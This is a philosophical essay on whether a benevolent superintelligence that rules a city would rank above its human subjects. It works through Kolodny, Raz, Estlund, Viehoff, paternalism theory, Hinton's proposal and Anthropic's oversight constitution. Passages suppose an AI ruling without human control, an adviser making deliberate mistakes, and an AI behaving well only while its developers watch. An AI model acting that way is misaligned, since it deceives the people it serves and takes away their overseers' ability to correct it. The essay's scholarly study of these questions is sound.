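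*Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?* defends this restriction by asking what it would mean to have equal, inferior or superior status with Indonesia, the Roman Catholic Church or Procter and Gamble. The comparison seems to Kolodny to be a category mistake, and he also excludes forces of nature. This is plausible up to a point. A company can cheat its customers and fire its staff, but a customer who complained of being the company's social inferior would puzzle people. Pettit, who disagrees with Kolodny about much else, accepts that a collective body can dominate people but not subordinate them.

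Kolodny repeated the restriction in 2025, when Sofia Alexandratos called his view of people too individualistic. He was willing to suppose that collectives and artificial persons have some claims of their own, but he held that only natural individuals have claims against inferiority, since only they can be inferior or superior to one another. He called this "plausible in itself" and did not argue for it further, perhaps because Alexandratos had not disputed it.

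One kind of freedom that Kolodny recognises is having no master, and he remarks that a solitary hermit has it. If only natural persons can be masters, then, oddly, people who obeyed a machine's orders from morning to night would have it too, provided no human being also gave them orders. Kolodny could still object to their situation. According to Pettit, he allows that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, though he finds subordination more clearly so.

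### Organisations and single agents

Kolodny's examples are all organisations, and organisations consist of people. An employee of Procter and Gamble deals with the company through a manager, who is a natural person and may well rank above her. Even if we decide that the company itself can't be her superior, she can still make the same complaint about the manager or the directors.

A superintelligence doesn't consist of people to whom the complaint could pass. Suppose a resident asks the open ruler to let her cross the city to see her sick mother. It knows her name, remembers what she told it last week, hears her out and refuses. A flood could also keep her at home, but she couldn't plead with it or obey it, and she wouldn't thank it for going down. The open ruler can have each advantage that makes one person another's superior in Kolodny's scheme. It has power over her and gives orders that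 she follows, and her neighbours may treat it with a respect they don't show her.

Kolodny places organisations and forces of nature in an entirely different moral category from individual people. If that category simply means everything that is not a natural person, the argument is circular. If it contains only things that nobody could sensibly call a person's equal, we have to find out whether a superintelligence is one of them.

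A defender might appeal instead to the origin of our concern with rank. Pettit quotes Kolodny's suggestion that our distaste for subordination is a legacy of the pecking orders of other social animals. Hens rank themselves against other hens, and the farmer has no place in that ranking, though he decides when they eat and when they die. A superintelligence might similarly rule people without having a rank among them. But Kolodny adds that symbols and self-consciousness have transformed this legacy almost beyond recall. People recognise rank in titles, forms of address and the right to interrupt, and a machine that speaks could have all of these. People would also understand the machine as giving them orders, whereas hens don't understand the farmer that way.

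### A copied mind, a merged mind and an artificial citizen

Suppose a mayor who rules by decree is dying, and technicians copy her mind into a computer. The copy keeps her memories and grudges and continues to issue decrees. If the residents ranked below the mayor, it is hard to believe that they have no superior once the copy takes over. So a superior doesn't need a biological body. The copy's rank also doesn't seem to depend on its continuing the life of someone who was once the residents' equal. If engineers built an identical mind from nothing, the residents would have the same dealings with it and the same reasons to resent those dealings.

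The copied mayor can enjoy being in charge, which a superintelligence might be unable to do. Someone could therefore say that only beings with feelings can be social superiors, rather than only natural persons. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) give a reason to doubt that this would help in *Artificial Persons*, although they are discussing who counts as a person, not who can be a superior. They point out that a human being who feels pleasure and pain only faintly is still everyone's equal in matters of justice. By the same reasoning, a duke who felt almost nothing would still outrank the tenants who took off their hats to him.

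Howells-Whitaker and Lazar expect artificial persons to be able to split into any number of identical duplicates, merge again and restore themselves from earlier copies, and they ask how many votes such a being should have. It is just as unclear what rank it would have. Suppose the open ruler speaks to each resident through a separate copy and merges all the copies every night. A copy that lasts a day may not be a person, since Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think personhood involves capacities that someone exercises over a whole life, and they are unsure whether anything could be a person only for a moment. The merged whole looks more like a collective, which Kolodny thinks can't be anyone's superior either.

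It would be strange if the ruler could avoid outranking people by merging its copies every night. Unlike Procter and Gamble, the whole system has no members with opinions and interests of their own, and it can answer the resident as a single agent. The number of agents does not seem to matter either. If the copies stayed separate and each could give her orders, her position would resemble that of someone in a low caste, who has many superiors but no single master.

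Icardi argues that people can be made inferior even where nobody can identify a superior individual. Dorothea Gädeke gives the example of a woman who avoids depending on any particular man, though sexist norms still disempower her. Kolodny replies that his idea of comparative power already covers such cases, but this reply works only if some group of people is better off. Where a machine has disempowered all human beings equally, only the machine has more power, so Kolodny would have to include it in the comparison.

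The hardest case for the restriction is an AI that is a citizen. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar start from John Rawls's political conception of the person, on which people are free and equal citizens because they have two "moral powers". One is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and be moved to act on them. The other is a capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of what is good in life. They argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system with no experiences could in principle be a person. They don't think current systems have these powers, and they expect developers would have to build them in deliberately.

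Rawls treats having the moral powers as a range property. Every point inside a circle is equally inside it, however close it lies to the edge. Likewise, everyone who has the two powers to the necessary minimum is equally a person, and being better at justice than one's neighbours doesn't make anyone more of a citizen. A superintelligence with both powers would then be the equal of the least gifted resident of the city. This largely undermines the claim that comparing an AI's social standing with a person's is a category mistake. If it makes sense to say that an AI is someone's equal, it also makes sense to ask whether a particular arrangement sets it above her, and an arrangement in which it alone gives orders surely does. Kolodny could still insist that artificial persons have claims but no rank, but he would need a better reason than that it is odd to compare oneself with a corporation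 such as Procter and Gamble.

This argument might not apply to a superintelligence that could never revise its devotion to human good, because it might lack the second moral power and so not be a person in Rawls's sense. Rawls also assumed that people are similar enough in ability that no one can dominate the rest. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar doubt that this would hold for artificial persons, and they recall Aristotle's remark that gods don't need to live in a city. They don't conclude that humans and artificial persons should have identical rights, and they leave open whether the two should share a constitution or live as something like two peoples. Two peoples who kept to their own affairs might seldom have to ask which was above the other, but a superintelligence that governed a human city could not avoid the question in this way.

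### Replacing officials with machines

Even if an artificial ruler can be a superior, it might free people from human superiors. In *Rule by Automation*, Sparks and Jayaram (2022) recommend automating many of the discretionary decisions officials make when they apply the law. They discuss the rule that police officers may search someone on "reasonable suspicion". The phrase is vague, and those who review searches often defer to the police, so the officer largely decides whom to search, even though citizens may have had an equal say in adopting the rule and may be able to contest a search afterwards. An automated system would apply the same criteria to everybody, and nobody would have to humour it. Sparks and Jayaram think automation would reduce domination, because the system has no will, and would also reduce hierarchy, because the system has no ends of its own and so can't twist the law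 to serve them.

Sparks and Jayaram also draw on Kolodny's favourable remarks about inherited laws. People have no continuing social relations with the dead, so they can't be the inferiors of long-dead lawmakers. Machines could try cases and enforce laws, which the dead can't do, but Sparks and Jayaram think machines are no more our social superiors than the dead are. The comparison suits a program that works out parking fines, but it suits the open ruler badly because, unlike dead lawmakers, that ruler can hear appeals and issue new orders.

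Sparks and Jayaram have some reservations about their own conclusion. They suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel uneasy, even if the sentence is just. A theory that requires only the absence of bad relationships cannot easily explain this unease. They therefore consider another reading of relational equality, on which people also need good relationships with those who have power over them.

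One proposal is that a judge and a defendant should be able to see that they might have been in each other's places. Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. If a society chose its rulers for life by drawing lots among small children, every subject might have been a ruler, but nobody would call the result democratic. They are more attracted to the idea that people should be able to judge those who judge them. A defendant can blame or resent a judge, and the judge can be affected by it. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes may not reproach the upper. People can criticise an automated system, but resenting it makes no sense if it has no will, good or bad. Sparks and Jayaram are unsure whether criticism alone would be enough for a democratic community.

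They add in a footnote that blame might make sense if the machine were a highly advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. A superintelligence might fit that description. But a machine with a will can also dominate people, so the same will would remove one of the main reasons for expecting machine rule to increase freedom.

The second reading also suggests a test for whether an artificial ruler ranks above people, one that doesn't require settling what kind of thing the ruler is. If residents could tell the open ruler that it had wronged them, and it had to answer for what it did, they would judge it in one respect even while they obeyed it. After thirty years of good orders, though, they might come to think it absurd or improper to reproach it at all. Its position would then resemble that of an upper caste in an important way.

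### Those who deploy the machine

Somebody has to put an automated system in charge, and *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule* (Müller 2023) argues that those who do so keep their power over everyone else. The paper considers whether algorithms could answer Kolodny's complaint that political authority means some people rule over others. If an algorithm decided on people's parole, welfare payments or dismissal from a job, they would still be subject to power, but apparently not to the power of other people. Müller grants that such rule might be more predictable and less discriminatory, but argues that the rules built into the algorithms only limit how those who deploy them can use their power. *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy* similarly argues that owners and managers in ride-hailing and food delivery dominate through the algorithms that run the work.

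Sparks and Jayaram anticipate this objection and partly accept it, since a bank's lending algorithm may simply carry out what the bankers want. They think an automated system could avoid being such a tool if the people's representatives introduced it, citizens could contest its decisions, and those decisions depended only on factors that everyone could accept. These conditions make the deployers answerable to citizens, but they don't help non-citizens who are subject to the system.

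Branford (2026), in *Dehumanising Borders*, argues that a migrant's relationship is ultimately with the citizens of the state she wants to enter, because its border guards act on the citizens' behalf and the citizens could demand reforms. If the state hands visa decisions to an AI system, it exercises power over her by imposing that choice on her. The arrangement might also allow the citizens to deny that they have an unequal relationship with her, because she now deals only with a machine. Branford compares them to feudal lords who let the weather or a roll of the dice decide what happens to their serfs. The lords would still be the serfs' superiors as long as they chose this method and could take the decisions back. Kolodny's theory allows for this, because lords and serfs are all natural persons.

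Branford also doubts that the AI systems under discussion could be party to a relationship of equals, because they can't recognise anyone's moral claims. But Branford suggests that an AI might take part in the moral community if its designers managed to give it suitable values, which would probably require machine equivalents of human moral sensitivity. A benevolent superintelligence might have these, and Branford's argument would then no longer exclude it from relationships with people, including unequal ones.

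### With and without human control

Suppose the company that built the open ruler can tell it what to order. When the ruler instructs the residents to stay indoors, the company's directors are commanding them through it, and the residents rank below the directors. The restriction to natural persons doesn't prevent this. The machine might even make the hierarchy steeper, since human rulers have always needed clerks and soldiers, who can deliberately work slowly, while the directors would need hardly anyone.

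But human control doesn't have to put some people above others. Kolodny thinks officials act democratically when they carry out the will of the people, formed by a process that gives each person an equal opportunity for influence. The superintelligence that administers quarantine under a statute could meet this standard if the legislature that controls it does. Citizens would follow the machine's orders, but none would have more say than the others over what it could order.

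If no human controls the superintelligence, the objections from Müller and Branford are much weaker. Its builders once made a choice for everyone, but they can't direct it now, and it orders them indoors along with everybody else. They are much like dead lawmakers, except that they can still benefit if they built in a preference for themselves. People under such a ruler might be more equal to one another than people in any large society so far, with no minister, police officer or employer giving them orders. That equality would depend on how the superintelligence treated them. If it regularly consulted a favoured few, they would have more influence than their neighbours over what happened to everyone, and by Kolodny's account of comparative power they would become their neighbours' superiors.

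The ruler itself would still be in command. Kolodny's reason for denying that it ranks above people is convincing for companies and states, but not for a single agent that hears people's pleas and overrules them. The restriction may nevertheless capture part of what is wrong with the worst human hierarchies. Part of a slave's complaint is that the master is only another human being, with no better claim to give orders than the slave has. People under an uncontrolled superintelligence could not make that complaint unless the superintelligence were a person in Rawls's sense and therefore their equal.

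## The view that command need not lower esteem or standing

An artificial ruler that ranks above people in command might not rank above them in anything else. When a pilot descends because an air traffic controller told her to, nobody concludes that she is a lesser person or bad at her job. If all command worked like this, people could live under the open ruler's orders without losing any esteem or moral standing. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of how orders can bind people includes no claim about those people's worth.

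### Raz's service conception of authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify a person in subjecting her will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that legitimate authorities help people do what they already have reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) sets out the conception's central claim, the normal justification thesis. Showing that a ruler has legitimate authority over a person normally requires showing that the person would probably comply better with her own reasons by accepting the ruler's directives as binding than by acting on those reasons directly.

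Only reasons that exist apart from the directives count. A resident under the nine-day quarantine already has reasons not to infect her neighbours, but she can't tell whether she is carrying the virus or whether six days would be enough. If she serves those reasons better by obeying than by guessing, the order binds her. The ruler could not make it binding just by threatening her with a fine, since her reason to avoid the fine would exist only because of the order.

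Raz also holds that an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons its subjects already have, so the open ruler may not keep people indoors merely to clear the streets for its own machines. A valid directive then replaces those reasons in the subject's thinking, and she doesn't weigh it against them. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains this through Raz's comparison with a court, whose verdict settles a case so that the parties may not argue it again. Finally, Raz's independence condition requires that acting well on the matter be more important than deciding for oneself. Government psychologists might choose a man's friends better than he would, but it may still be better that he chooses them.

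Raz compares two options open to the same resident, obeying the ruler or relying on her own judgment. He doesn't compare her worth with the ruler's. The ruler doesn't always have to know more than she does, either. Raz thinks political authority rests largely on the ability to coordinate people, and someone with no special wisdom can tell drivers which side of the road to use.

But because Raz's theory doesn't mention worth, it is also compatible with contempt. Thomas Christiano imagines George, an opponent of the Nazis who agrees to run their chemical weapons factory because he is less competent than anyone else they might appoint. George slows production best by following Nazi orders, so the normal justification thesis seems to give the Nazis authority over him. Some philosophers add conditions, such as Nathan Adams's requirement that an authority be trustworthy and accept responsibility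 for its power. Raz's theory shows that command and equal worth can go together, but it can't guarantee that they will unless something is added to it.

Raz meant his theory to restrict governments. It justifies authority only over particular people on particular subjects, and Raz doubts that any state has all the authority it claims. An expert pharmacologist may have no duty to defer to officials about the safety of a drug. A superintelligence would know more than both the pharmacologist and the officials about drugs and everything else, so the same test could give it authority over almost everyone on almost every subject. The independence condition would then be the main restriction left, and it is vague. Placani argues that people may be unable to compare the value of acting well with the value of deciding for themselves, in which case they can't tell where the authority stops.

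A superintelligence could also tell people what it knows. A resident who took its advice seriously might then do what she has reason to do about as well as one who obeyed its orders, so a binding order would add little. Quarantine is an exception, because it works only if nearly everybody stays in at the same time. This suggests that even on Raz's theory, the open ruler would need to give far fewer orders than its knowledge seems to justify.

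On Raz's view, people must also be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Placani doubts that they can, because she thinks the normal justification thesis gives them reason only to act *as if* an authority were legitimate, which a person can do without believing that it is. Residents could check the open ruler's forecasts against what happened, but it would be much harder to check whether its orders served their reasons better than their own choices would have. They might end up obeying on the working assumption that the ruler is legitimate. That would be a weak basis for legitimacy, but it would let a resident follow orders for years without forming any opinion about her own rank.

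### Knowing better and being the boss

David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) that knowing what should be done is not enough to show that someone ought to rule. He calls this mistaken inference the "expert/boss fallacy". "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient about his appendix, but her right to remove it comes mainly from his consent.

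Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for another basis for rule. He argues that its justification must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy and vicious views do not qualify, but many that are merely mistaken do. Even if the pope had direct access to God's will, a state could not justify coercing atheists by appealing to Catholic doctrine, because atheists can reasonably doubt that he has such access. In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund made the same argument about rule by economists or college graduates. His objection requires only that some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups know best, whether or not he doubts it himself.

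After thirty years of accurate forecasts, few reasonable people would doubt that the open ruler understood epidemics. They could still doubt that it knew how many days of everyone's freedom a life is worth, because accurate forecasts don't show that. Estlund's objection is therefore much weaker against letting the ruler choose the means of policy, but it keeps its force against letting the ruler choose the ends.

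Estlund does not object to bosses as such. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he agrees with Caplan that a majority bosses people too, and says that the question "What makes you boss?" sometimes has a satisfactory answer. His model is the jury, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the right result and this is evident from all qualified points of view. Estlund also suggests that an authority can bind people as though they had consented if it would be wrong for them to refuse consent. A defender of the open ruler might say that refusing is wrong when nobody else can stop a plague. But Estlund allows democratic decisions to bind even where a more accurate procedure exists, so greater accuracy would not by itself entitle the ruler to replace the legislature.

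*The Limits of Razian Authority* discusses Scott Hershovitz's objection that Raz's test fails to rule out rational and expert dictators, and finds it stronger than the charge that Raz sets no limits on what an authority may command. Disagreement among humans about whom to trust gives some protection against such dictators. *Authority and Expertise* argues that in a society with many outlooks, citizens usually either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones. A superintelligence might remove this protection by being the best guide for both Catholics and socialists, each by their own standards.

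Darwall objects to Raz with the example of a financial adviser. Her client would do better by following her instructions, but she can't demand that he comply, and he doesn't have to answer to her if he ignores them. Darwall thinks authority includes a right to make such demands, so he concludes that Raz has not explained it. Raz replies that a person can have a duty to obey without owing it to the authority. On his view, a resident who breaks quarantine may wrong her neighbours without wronging the ruler. That makes obedience less degrading, since part of a vassal's humiliation is owing obedience to the lord personally.

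### Why people accept the power

A legitimate ruler might still outrank its subjects. In *Power and Equality*, Viehoff (2019) compares two societies to find what turns an advantage into superior status. In one, doctors on duty may park where others may not, and everybody makes way for their flashing lights. In the other, lords have the same privileges for their carriages. The lords are plainly other people's superiors, but the doctors need not be. Viehoff attributes the difference to how each society justifies the privileges. People make way for doctors because this serves everyone's interests, counted equally, whereas they make way for lords because they think lords matter more.

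Viehoff thinks the same is true of political power. He imagines two nomadic tribes in conflict over hunting grounds. A woman from one tribe happens to meet a member of the other, and they negotiate a wide-ranging agreement. Nobody appointed her, and many members of her tribe might have preferred different terms, but the tribe follows the agreement for years because there is no better way to prevent fighting. She has had more power than anyone else in the tribe, but Viehoff denies that this makes her their superior.

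If residents follow the open ruler's orders because the orders protect everyone equally, Viehoff's theory implies that the ruler need not have superior status either. But if the society came to believe that the ruler should decide because it is a greater being, the same orders would express a hierarchy. The ruler's case also differs from the negotiator's because the ruler keeps ruling, while the negotiator goes back to hunting with everybody else. Viehoff adds that friends need equal power, so people might be unable to have a friendship of equals with the ruler even if they had equal status.

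Cox (2022), in *Democracy and Social Equality*, argues that unequal power threatens social equality only because people can use it to extract deference. In one of his examples, faulty voting machines count half the citizens' votes twice, but no result changes and nobody finds out. In another, the machines count all votes equally, but everyone believes that some count double, and the supposedly favoured citizens lord it over the rest. Cox sees no social inequality in the first society and plenty in the second. By this reasoning, a ruler that wanted no flattery and gave flatterers no advantage would remove much of the danger. But the extra votes in Cox's example change no results, whereas the open ruler keeps a whole city at home. Cox also recognises that power may attract deference that nobody has tried to extract.

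### Controllers, politicians, parents and slave officials

Air traffic control is a clear case of obedience without low esteem. Columbia News' *The Complex World of Air Traffic Controllers* recounts how more than 650 facilities coordinated to ground 4,000 flights in two hours on 11 September 2001. Controllers and pilots are mostly strangers, and Flying's *Pilots vs. Controllers* calls the chance that a controller at a regional centre has met a given pilot minuscule. Pilots also obey a machine without regarding it as their superior. If an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the crew to climb, they are supposed to climb, even when a controller has told them to descend.

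The device has no views about pilots, though, and the controller's authority is very narrow. It covers the movement of the aircraft, ends with the flight, and gives way to the pilot's judgment in an emergency. The open ruler's authority would have no such limits, so the example supports narrow command by a superintelligence much better than it supports general rule.

Elected officials have broader power. Viehoff once knew his local member of parliament fairly well and never thought of him as a social superior. Kolodny would say this is because representatives act as the people's agents. Viehoff replies that voters have little real control over how their representatives vote, and that what matters is whether officials hold power for the sake of the people they represent. If he is right, a superintelligence nobody controlled could hold power without being anyone's social superior. But the member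 of parliament could lose his seat, had to obey the laws he voted for, and had only one vote among hundreds. Viehoff's sense that they were equals may have depended on these facts more than he allows.

Esteem can also exist without command. The Berggruen Institute's *Hierarchy is either strictly constrained or it is indefensible* approves of an arrangement in which experts are esteemed but often advise from outside and don't make the decisions. A mayor may admire her chief epidemiologist more than any politician she knows and still overrule him about the schools.

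Parents command their children and often put the children's interests ahead of their own. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, treat hierarchy and care as separate functions of relationships, and both are prominent between parent and child. A four-year-old can therefore have very little power but very high standing, at least with regard to her interests. Her views count for less, and her parents may put her to bed at seven even if she argues well for staying up. Viehoff does not regard minors as an inferior class, since their different legal position need not imply that they matter less.

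However, children grow up to be their parents' equals, and nearly everyone who gives orders as a parent once took them as a child, whereas adults under a superintelligence would not become its equals. A competent adult may also take orders given for her own good as an insult, which a small child has no reason to do.

In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson describes people who commanded others while ranking below them in honour. They included slaves and former slaves in the Roman emperor's household, slave soldiers in Islamic states, and eunuchs at the Byzantine and Chinese courts. Some commanded armies or managed treasuries, and free people could obey them while despising them. Patterson argues that they had no honour of their own because their power belonged to a master who could withdraw it or have them killed.

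Pallas, a former slave who ran the emperor Claudius's finances, shows how unstable this could be. The Senate voted him fifteen million sesterces and the insignia of a praetor, a senior magistrate. About half a century later, Pliny the Younger read of these honours on Pallas's tomb and wrote to a friend in disgust. As Cox would predict, Pallas's power had brought him the outward signs of esteem, but Pliny did not think he deserved them.

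Of these cases, only the slave officials clearly have broad power over adults without receiving higher esteem. They are much more like a superintelligence that human masters control, such as the one that administers quarantine for a legislature, than like the open ruler, which has no master. They also suggest that people could keep their self-respect under a machine's orders by looking down on the machine, which is an unattractive solution.

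### Authority that grows out of advice

A superintelligence that only makes recommendations might still acquire authority over a city. Suppose it recommends closing the schools in four outbreaks, and the mayor does so each time with good results. In the fifth outbreak she keeps them open against its advice, and eleven people die. Her successor does not go against the advice. Parents begin to arrange childcare as soon as the advice appears, insurers refuse to cover schools that ignore it, and a court treats departing from it as negligence. The city stops employing epidemiologists, so nobody is left who could draft another plan.

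Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, worry about a similar change in AI systems that summarise what a population thinks. They want people to use the summaries as compasses, which suggest directions, and warn that people who rely on them too much may come to treat them as prescriptions. They mention Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer interviews a single "voter of the year" and then decides who will run the country. In the story, the public is still consulted as a ritual but has lost almost all its influence.

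Habitual obedience isn't always bad. *Against Deference to Authority* argues, against Raz, that a habit of obeying the state, which people can break when they have good reason, probably leads to better results than treating its orders as excluding other reasons. It also says that habits save time and reduce the influence of bias. But people learn when to break a habit from the occasions when it fails them. If the adviser is always right, the habit never fails, and after a generation nobody can tell whether people would still notice a bad recommendation.

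The adviser could try to prevent this in several ways, most of which have serious drawbacks. It could withhold some of its advice so that people stay in practice, but people might die in an outbreak it could have warned them about. Making deliberate mistakes would be worse, since it would be both dishonest and dangerous. It could also ask the mayor to draft her own plan before reading its advice. The delay would matter little if she had time, but it would do great harm in an emergency.

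A more promising method is to separate facts from choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes theoretical authorities, who give people reasons to believe something, from practical authorities, who give them reasons to act. The adviser could state how many infections to expect if the city closes its schools, its offices or neither, and decline to recommend one. The mayor would believe its figures but still have to decide. This would work best where several answers are defensible. Where one option is plainly better, the figures amount to a recommendation, and the adviser could avoid practical authority only by saying less than it knows.

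The residents need not think less of themselves for following good advice, any more than drivers do for following a navigation app. But if officials stop consulting them because the adviser's figures seem to settle every question, the residents' views will count for less in public decisions, even though their interests count as much as before.

### Hinton's mother and baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has proposed a relationship in which the more capable party would not dominate. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that developers should try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He doubted that people could keep a much more intelligent system submissive. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he didn't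 know how developers could technically give AI such instincts.

A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense. Its crying gets her out of bed because she cares about it, but she decides what it eats and where it sleeps, and it can't replace her. The baby has very high standing but almost no power. Hinton's proposal is therefore a way to secure people's standing while leaving the superintelligence in command, and on Pettit's view it would still dominate them.

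Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, objected at the time that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, preferred to build collaborative relationships between people and AI. Li's objection bears on rank, because a person can be safe and loved and still want others to treat her as an adult. Hinton could answer that dignity is no use to people if they don't survive. That reply is fair if the only alternative to a motherly superintelligence is an indifferent one, but it doesn't show that a motherly one would treat people as equals.

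The comparison also omits that good mothers prepare their children to manage without them. A superintelligence that did the same would hand over decisions as people became able to make them, and would regard permanent dependence as a failure. Earp and colleagues separate care from hierarchy, which suggests that designers could try to build an AI that cared for people as a mother does without giving it a mother's authority.

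### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that describes how they should behave and is used to train them. It puts humans in command by asking Claude, during the current period of AI development, to prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, even over its other ethical commitments. Claude may disagree openly and refuse to take part in what it thinks is wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to stop its legitimate overseers from correcting it or shutting it down.

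Anthropic says it asks Claude to accept human oversight because training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without anyone, including the model, knowing. The company does not argue that Claude's interests matter less than a person's, and it treats Claude's moral status as an open question. It also does not rely on a low opinion of Claude's abilities, which it expects to exceed human abilities in many areas. It says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

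This justification differs from Raz's, which would require that Claude act better by following its overseers than by following its own judgment. Anthropic accepts that oversight will sometimes lead to worse results, since a model with good values would also hold back in cases where resisting would have been right. It accepts this because people can't yet reliably tell a model with good values from one with bad values. A very capable being can be under this kind of command without anyone thinking it stupid or unimportant.

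A superintelligence that ruled people could not simply give this reason for its rule. Anthropic's case for oversight is based on what people don't yet know about Claude, so the case would weaken as they learned more. The open ruler might know the residents very well and command them because it had found their judgment worse than its own. Better information would then strengthen its case, and it would have no reason to expect its rule to end.

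The constitution is also only a statement of reasons, by a company that profits from Claude's work. Anthropic acknowledges that it has far more information and power than Claude does, and that this raises ethical questions if Claude has moral status. On Viehoff's account, status depends on how a society as a whole justifies an inequality. Many people who give Claude instructions probably think of it as a tool with no interests to consider. If Claude does have interests, it already has low standing in their eyes, whatever reasons Anthropic has published.

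## The view that orders for one's own good imply a low opinion

An air traffic controller who tells a pilot to descend is not judging how she runs her life. Suppose the open ruler orders the same pilot to give up mountaineering, because it thinks the pleasure she gets from climbing isn't worth the danger. She knows the danger as well as any climber does, and she endangers nobody else. The ruler would have no reason to give this order unless it expected her to choose badly without it. The order therefore seems to imply a low opinion of her, however kindly the ruler puts it.

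If orders for one's own good imply a low opinion, benevolence makes the problem worse. A tyrant who sent a pilot to work in a mine would be using her, but he wouldn't be correcting her. A benevolent ruler has a reason to step in whenever people are about to choose something worse than it would have chosen for them, and a superintelligence would find such occasions everywhere.

### Three accounts of the insult

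The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines paternalism as interfering with people against their will on the ground that they will be better off or safer. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), thinks the core of paternalism is a negative judgment about someone's ability to advance their own interests. On his view, paternalism doesn't have to limit anyone's freedom. A government that subsidises visits to a nature park because it thinks people undervalue natural beauty leaves everyone free to stay at home. Quong still objects that the subsidy treats citizens as if they couldn't learn to appreciate valuable things without a financial incentive.

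Quong argues that paternalism denies people's moral status as free and equal citizens. In one version of his argument, treating an adult as unable to pursue her own good effectively is demeaning in itself. In the other, it is insulting because paternalists usually believe they have the judgment or willpower that she lacks. Quong accepts that the benefits of a paternalistic policy can outweigh this wrong, but he thinks the wrong always counts against the policy.

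The comparison is especially awkward for a superintelligence. A legislator who votes for a seat-belt law can admit that she forgets her own belt, and the law will bind her too. The open ruler has no body for a seat belt to protect, so it can't present its orders as something that "we" impose on ourselves because we share the same weaknesses. It could say that it has no more willpower than people do and simply lacks their temptations. But it couldn't make a similar claim about judgment, because it weighs evidence as people do, but much better.

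Seana Shiffrin locates the insult in replacing someone's judgment on a matter that is theirs to decide. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, quotes her view that behaviour may be paternalistic if its motive is simply that the paternalist knows better, or could do better, what the other person "has authority for doing herself". The motive doesn't have to be concern for that person's welfare. Suppose a resident has written a speech for her father's funeral, and the open ruler substitutes a better one for the sake of the mourners. The ruler may think she writes well, but it has still put its judgment in place of hers on a speech that was hers to write.

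This difference matters because a superintelligence could avoid Quong's complaint much more easily than Shiffrin's. It could regard someone as an excellent judge of her own interests by human standards and still know better. If Shiffrin is right, that esteem would not make its interference acceptable.

Hojlund (2022), in *What should relational egalitarians believe?*, goes further than either of them by arguing that paternalistic beliefs are objectionable even if nobody acts on them. In her view, believing that other people are unlikely to manage a situation for their own good is a failure to regard them as equals in their moral agency, even when the evidence supports the belief. The adviser, which gives no orders, would therefore fail to regard the mayor as an equal as soon as it expected her to mishandle her own affairs. A superintelligence couldn't avoid this objection by giving up command.

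### Whether a belief is enough

Hojlund's claim is one version of a common view among relational egalitarians, that people relate as equals only if they both *regard* and *treat* each other as equals. Bengtson and Munch (2024), in *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe*, ask what justifies requiring equal regard. They start with Albert, a white racist who thinks black people are morally inferior and shouts slurs at a black man in the street. Albert neither regards nor treats the man as an equal. They then imagine Connor, who holds the same belief but has read a complicated treatise on how one ought to treat moral inferiors and can't work out what it tells him to do. His belief therefore never affects his deliberations or actions. When he meets a black man called Derek, he walks past him as he would anyone else.

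Connor doesn't regard Derek as an equal, but Bengtson and Munch can't find an argument in the literature that explains why this is unjust. Samuel Scheffler says that equals are disposed to give one another's strong interests the same weight in their joint decisions, and Connor has this disposition. Connor's belief doesn't limit anyone's freedom, and since nobody can detect it, it doesn't damage anyone's self-respect.

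Bengtson and Munch are less convincing in their response to Lewis Ross, who thinks that citizens are owed a level playing field for earning one another's esteem. They argue that Connor deliberates and acts exactly like Erika, who has no racist beliefs, so if her playing field is level, his must be too. But esteem is an attitude, so people have to earn it in other people's minds, and in Connor's mind Derek starts lower than a white man would, even if this makes no difference to what Connor does. Bengtson and Munch reply that this objection assumes what it needs to prove. The objection may not show an injustice, but it does show an inequality of esteem.

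The best reply to them comes from philosophers who think a belief can itself wrong someone. Rima Basu argues that we depend on others for our self-respect, that we care how they think of us, and that our beliefs about one another are part of our relationships. Mark Schroeder gives the example of a jealous wife who suspects her innocent husband of cheating. He thinks the suspicion itself damages the marriage, whatever she does about it.

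Bengtson and Munch answer that examples like this come from intimate relationships, and that fellow citizens may not owe one another what spouses do. They also object that if beliefs alone were a way of relating to people, we could relate unequally to Inca peasants who died centuries ago. This second objection seems weaker, because someone could hold that people must be able to affect each other to have a relationship, and that beliefs matter once they have one. The point about intimacy is harder to answer, but it might not excuse a superintelligence that had talked with a resident every day for twenty years. She might know it far better than she knew most of her fellow citizens, and care much more about what it thought of her.

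Bengtson and Munch conclude that relational egalitarians could drop the demand for equal regard, weaken it, or find a new argument for it. They illustrate the drawback of dropping it with a "strategic racist" who treats black people as equals only because he fears criticism. They suspect that egalitarians would be unhappy with a society in which some people behaved well for that reason. People might also be unhappy with a superintelligence that treated them as equals only while its developers were watching.

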